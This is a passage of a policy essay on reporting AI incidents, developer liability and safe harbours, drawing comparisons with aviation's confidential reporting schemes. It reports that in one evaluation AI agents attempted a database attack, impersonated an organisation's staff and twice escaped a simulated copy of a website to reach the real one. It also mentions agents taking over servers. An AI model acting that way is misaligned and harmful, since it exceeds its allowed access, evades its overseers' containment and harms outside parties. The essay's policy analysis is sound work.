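The developer would run the test if skipping it added more than $10 million to the expected cost of each undetected flaw. Negligence law can have this effect by making developers liable for what they should have known, since a court may ask what a reasonable developer would have checked. But the threat of liability is still weak when AI agents break into computer systems. Fischer and Presta write that developers mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack somebody, partly because the main US computer crime law requires proof of intentional access.

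An auditor can notice that an obvious test is missing. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed a non-binding White House accord that includes audits. On 3 December 2026 the administration's task force and company leaders agreed that the developers should hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

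In October 2026 the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers, and while there they attempted a database attack and impersonated Epoch's staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they recognised it as a copy and twice got back to the real one.

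Both organisations published reports on the same day, though no regulator required it. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, thinks each was disciplined by its certainty that the other would publish. If so, a developer faces much less of this pressure when a red team working on a sealed network finds a dangerous ability, since no outsider has an account to publish.

### GovAI's proposals and their critics

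The research organisation GovAI published seven recommendations in September 2026. It wants governments to:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something
5. specify what data developers must preserve
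6. run trials of safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports
7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry

The first two would bring in many events that existing thresholds exclude, perhaps including the Hugging Face break-in. They would also make testing more expensive. Suppose the test in the example has a further 20% chance of revealing a near miss that saves the developer nothing to know about, and that reporting it costs $10 million. The expected gain, even with the safe harbour, falls to:

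0.1 × (50 − 10) − 0.2 × 10 = 2

This only just covers the cost of the test. A government that adopted the wider duties without the safe harbour could discourage some testing, so the proposals work better together. Near-miss reports also need to be easy to file, perhaps on a one-page form.

The third and fifth recommendations limit what a company gains by avoiding knowledge of a flaw. If it must keep its logs and an outsider may later read them, the flaw may be discovered anyway.

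The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary information sharing generally suits near misses better than formal reporting. Voluntary sharing is less of a burden on companies, but it lets them withhold the near misses that embarrass them most.

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* describes a scheme of this kind, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), proposed by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and others. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days when appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. Believing that an environment was simulated would not excuse a member from reporting, so break-ins like Anthropic's would have to be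 reported.

But the draft contains no legal safe harbour, as TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* points out. A plaintiff could therefore obtain a confidential report to SAFE, which would give a company's lawyers reason to keep such reports vague.

Federal policy has wavered. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House task force's October warning to developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." According to Emergent, the task force urged agencies at a meeting on 12 November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report critical incidents voluntarily.

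It is unclear whether developers would benefit from the relief. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, says the meeting discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. If the relief is for those organisations, it protects victims of attacks rather than the companies whose models misbehave. Either way, a recommendation to federal agencies does not prevent lawsuits by private parties or action by state attorneys general.

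### How aviation does it

Since 1976, US pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report safety problems confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, although the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), punishes violations. NASA removes names and other identifying details before a report enters the database. *AI Incident Reporting*, a review of such schemes, notes that people attribute the system's success to reporting that is confidential, voluntary and non-punitive.

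In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, one pilot describes using it. Another radio call drowned out part of an instruction, so the pilot heard permission to enter controlled airspace when the controller had said to stay out. The plane briefly entered a corner of the zone. No harm resulted, but the report recorded how an ordinary radio overlap could put an aircraft in the wrong place.

Such a report can spare a pilot a fine or a licence suspension, but only under these conditions:

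- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Even then, the FAA can record the violation if it learns of it from another source. A pilot who knowingly cut through the zone to save time would not qualify.

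Copying the scheme for AI would be difficult. Removing names can keep reporters anonymous when there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. A description of the model and the test might identify the developer. The scheme also mainly protects individuals who admit their own mistakes, whereas an AI incident report usually concerns a company.

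The FAA's separate programme for companies is a closer match. An airline can avoid a civil penalty if it discloses an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation at once and makes a lasting repair. The FAA knows which airline is reporting, so the programme does not depend on anonymity.

### Whether a safe harbour would shield wrongdoing

A reckless developer could release its model on a poorly sealed network, harm somebody, report promptly and avoid punishment. Even an honest developer might take less care, because a safe harbour makes flaws cheaper. In the example, suppose the developer could prevent the flaw altogether by spending $4 million on better engineering. Suppose also that, in some cases, the flaw would lead the model to break into an outsider's server during the test and cause $30 million of damage. These are the developer's expected costs, in millions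 of dollars:

| Choice | No safe harbour | Safe harbour | Safe harbour, and the developer pays for the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the test | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Test, repair and report | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Prevent the flaw | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A safe harbour leads the developer to switch from preventing the flaw to testing for it and repairing it. If the test hurts nobody, this is a good outcome because it costs $3 million instead of $4 million. But if the flaw leads to a break-in, the outsider's expected loss is 0.1 × $30 million = $3 million, which raises the total to $6 million. Making the developer compensate the outsider restores the incentive to prevent the flaw. A sensible safe harbour would therefore reduce government penalties but leave victims' claims intact.

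The Institute for Security and Technology opposes a blanket safe harbour for severe harms. The framework it analysed requires a federal centre to evaluate models before release but doesn't let the centre block them, and the institute considers liability the backstop for the framework's other duties. This objection is much weaker against waiving penalties for a near miss that a developer reports within three days.

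*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper from IAPS, a policy institute that supports safe harbours, suggests combining them with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting and with approved auditors who can help detect it. A company would then lose more by filing a misleading report than a frank one.

"Inadvertent" will be the hardest condition to apply. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests soon after agents took over one of its servers. A regulator could see the restart as an honest misjudgement or as recklessness, and would need internal messages to decide which it was. If a developer could withhold those messages and still claim the protection, the exclusion for reckless conduct would be almost impossible to enforce.

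A rule modelled on aviation rules could waive the state's penalties for the hypothetical break-in of 1 February 2027 if the developer reported it by 4 February, preserved its logs and repaired the test network. The developer would still have to warn the victim and pay for the damage. The waiver would not apply if an investigator later found that managers had known the network was open and ordered the test anyway.
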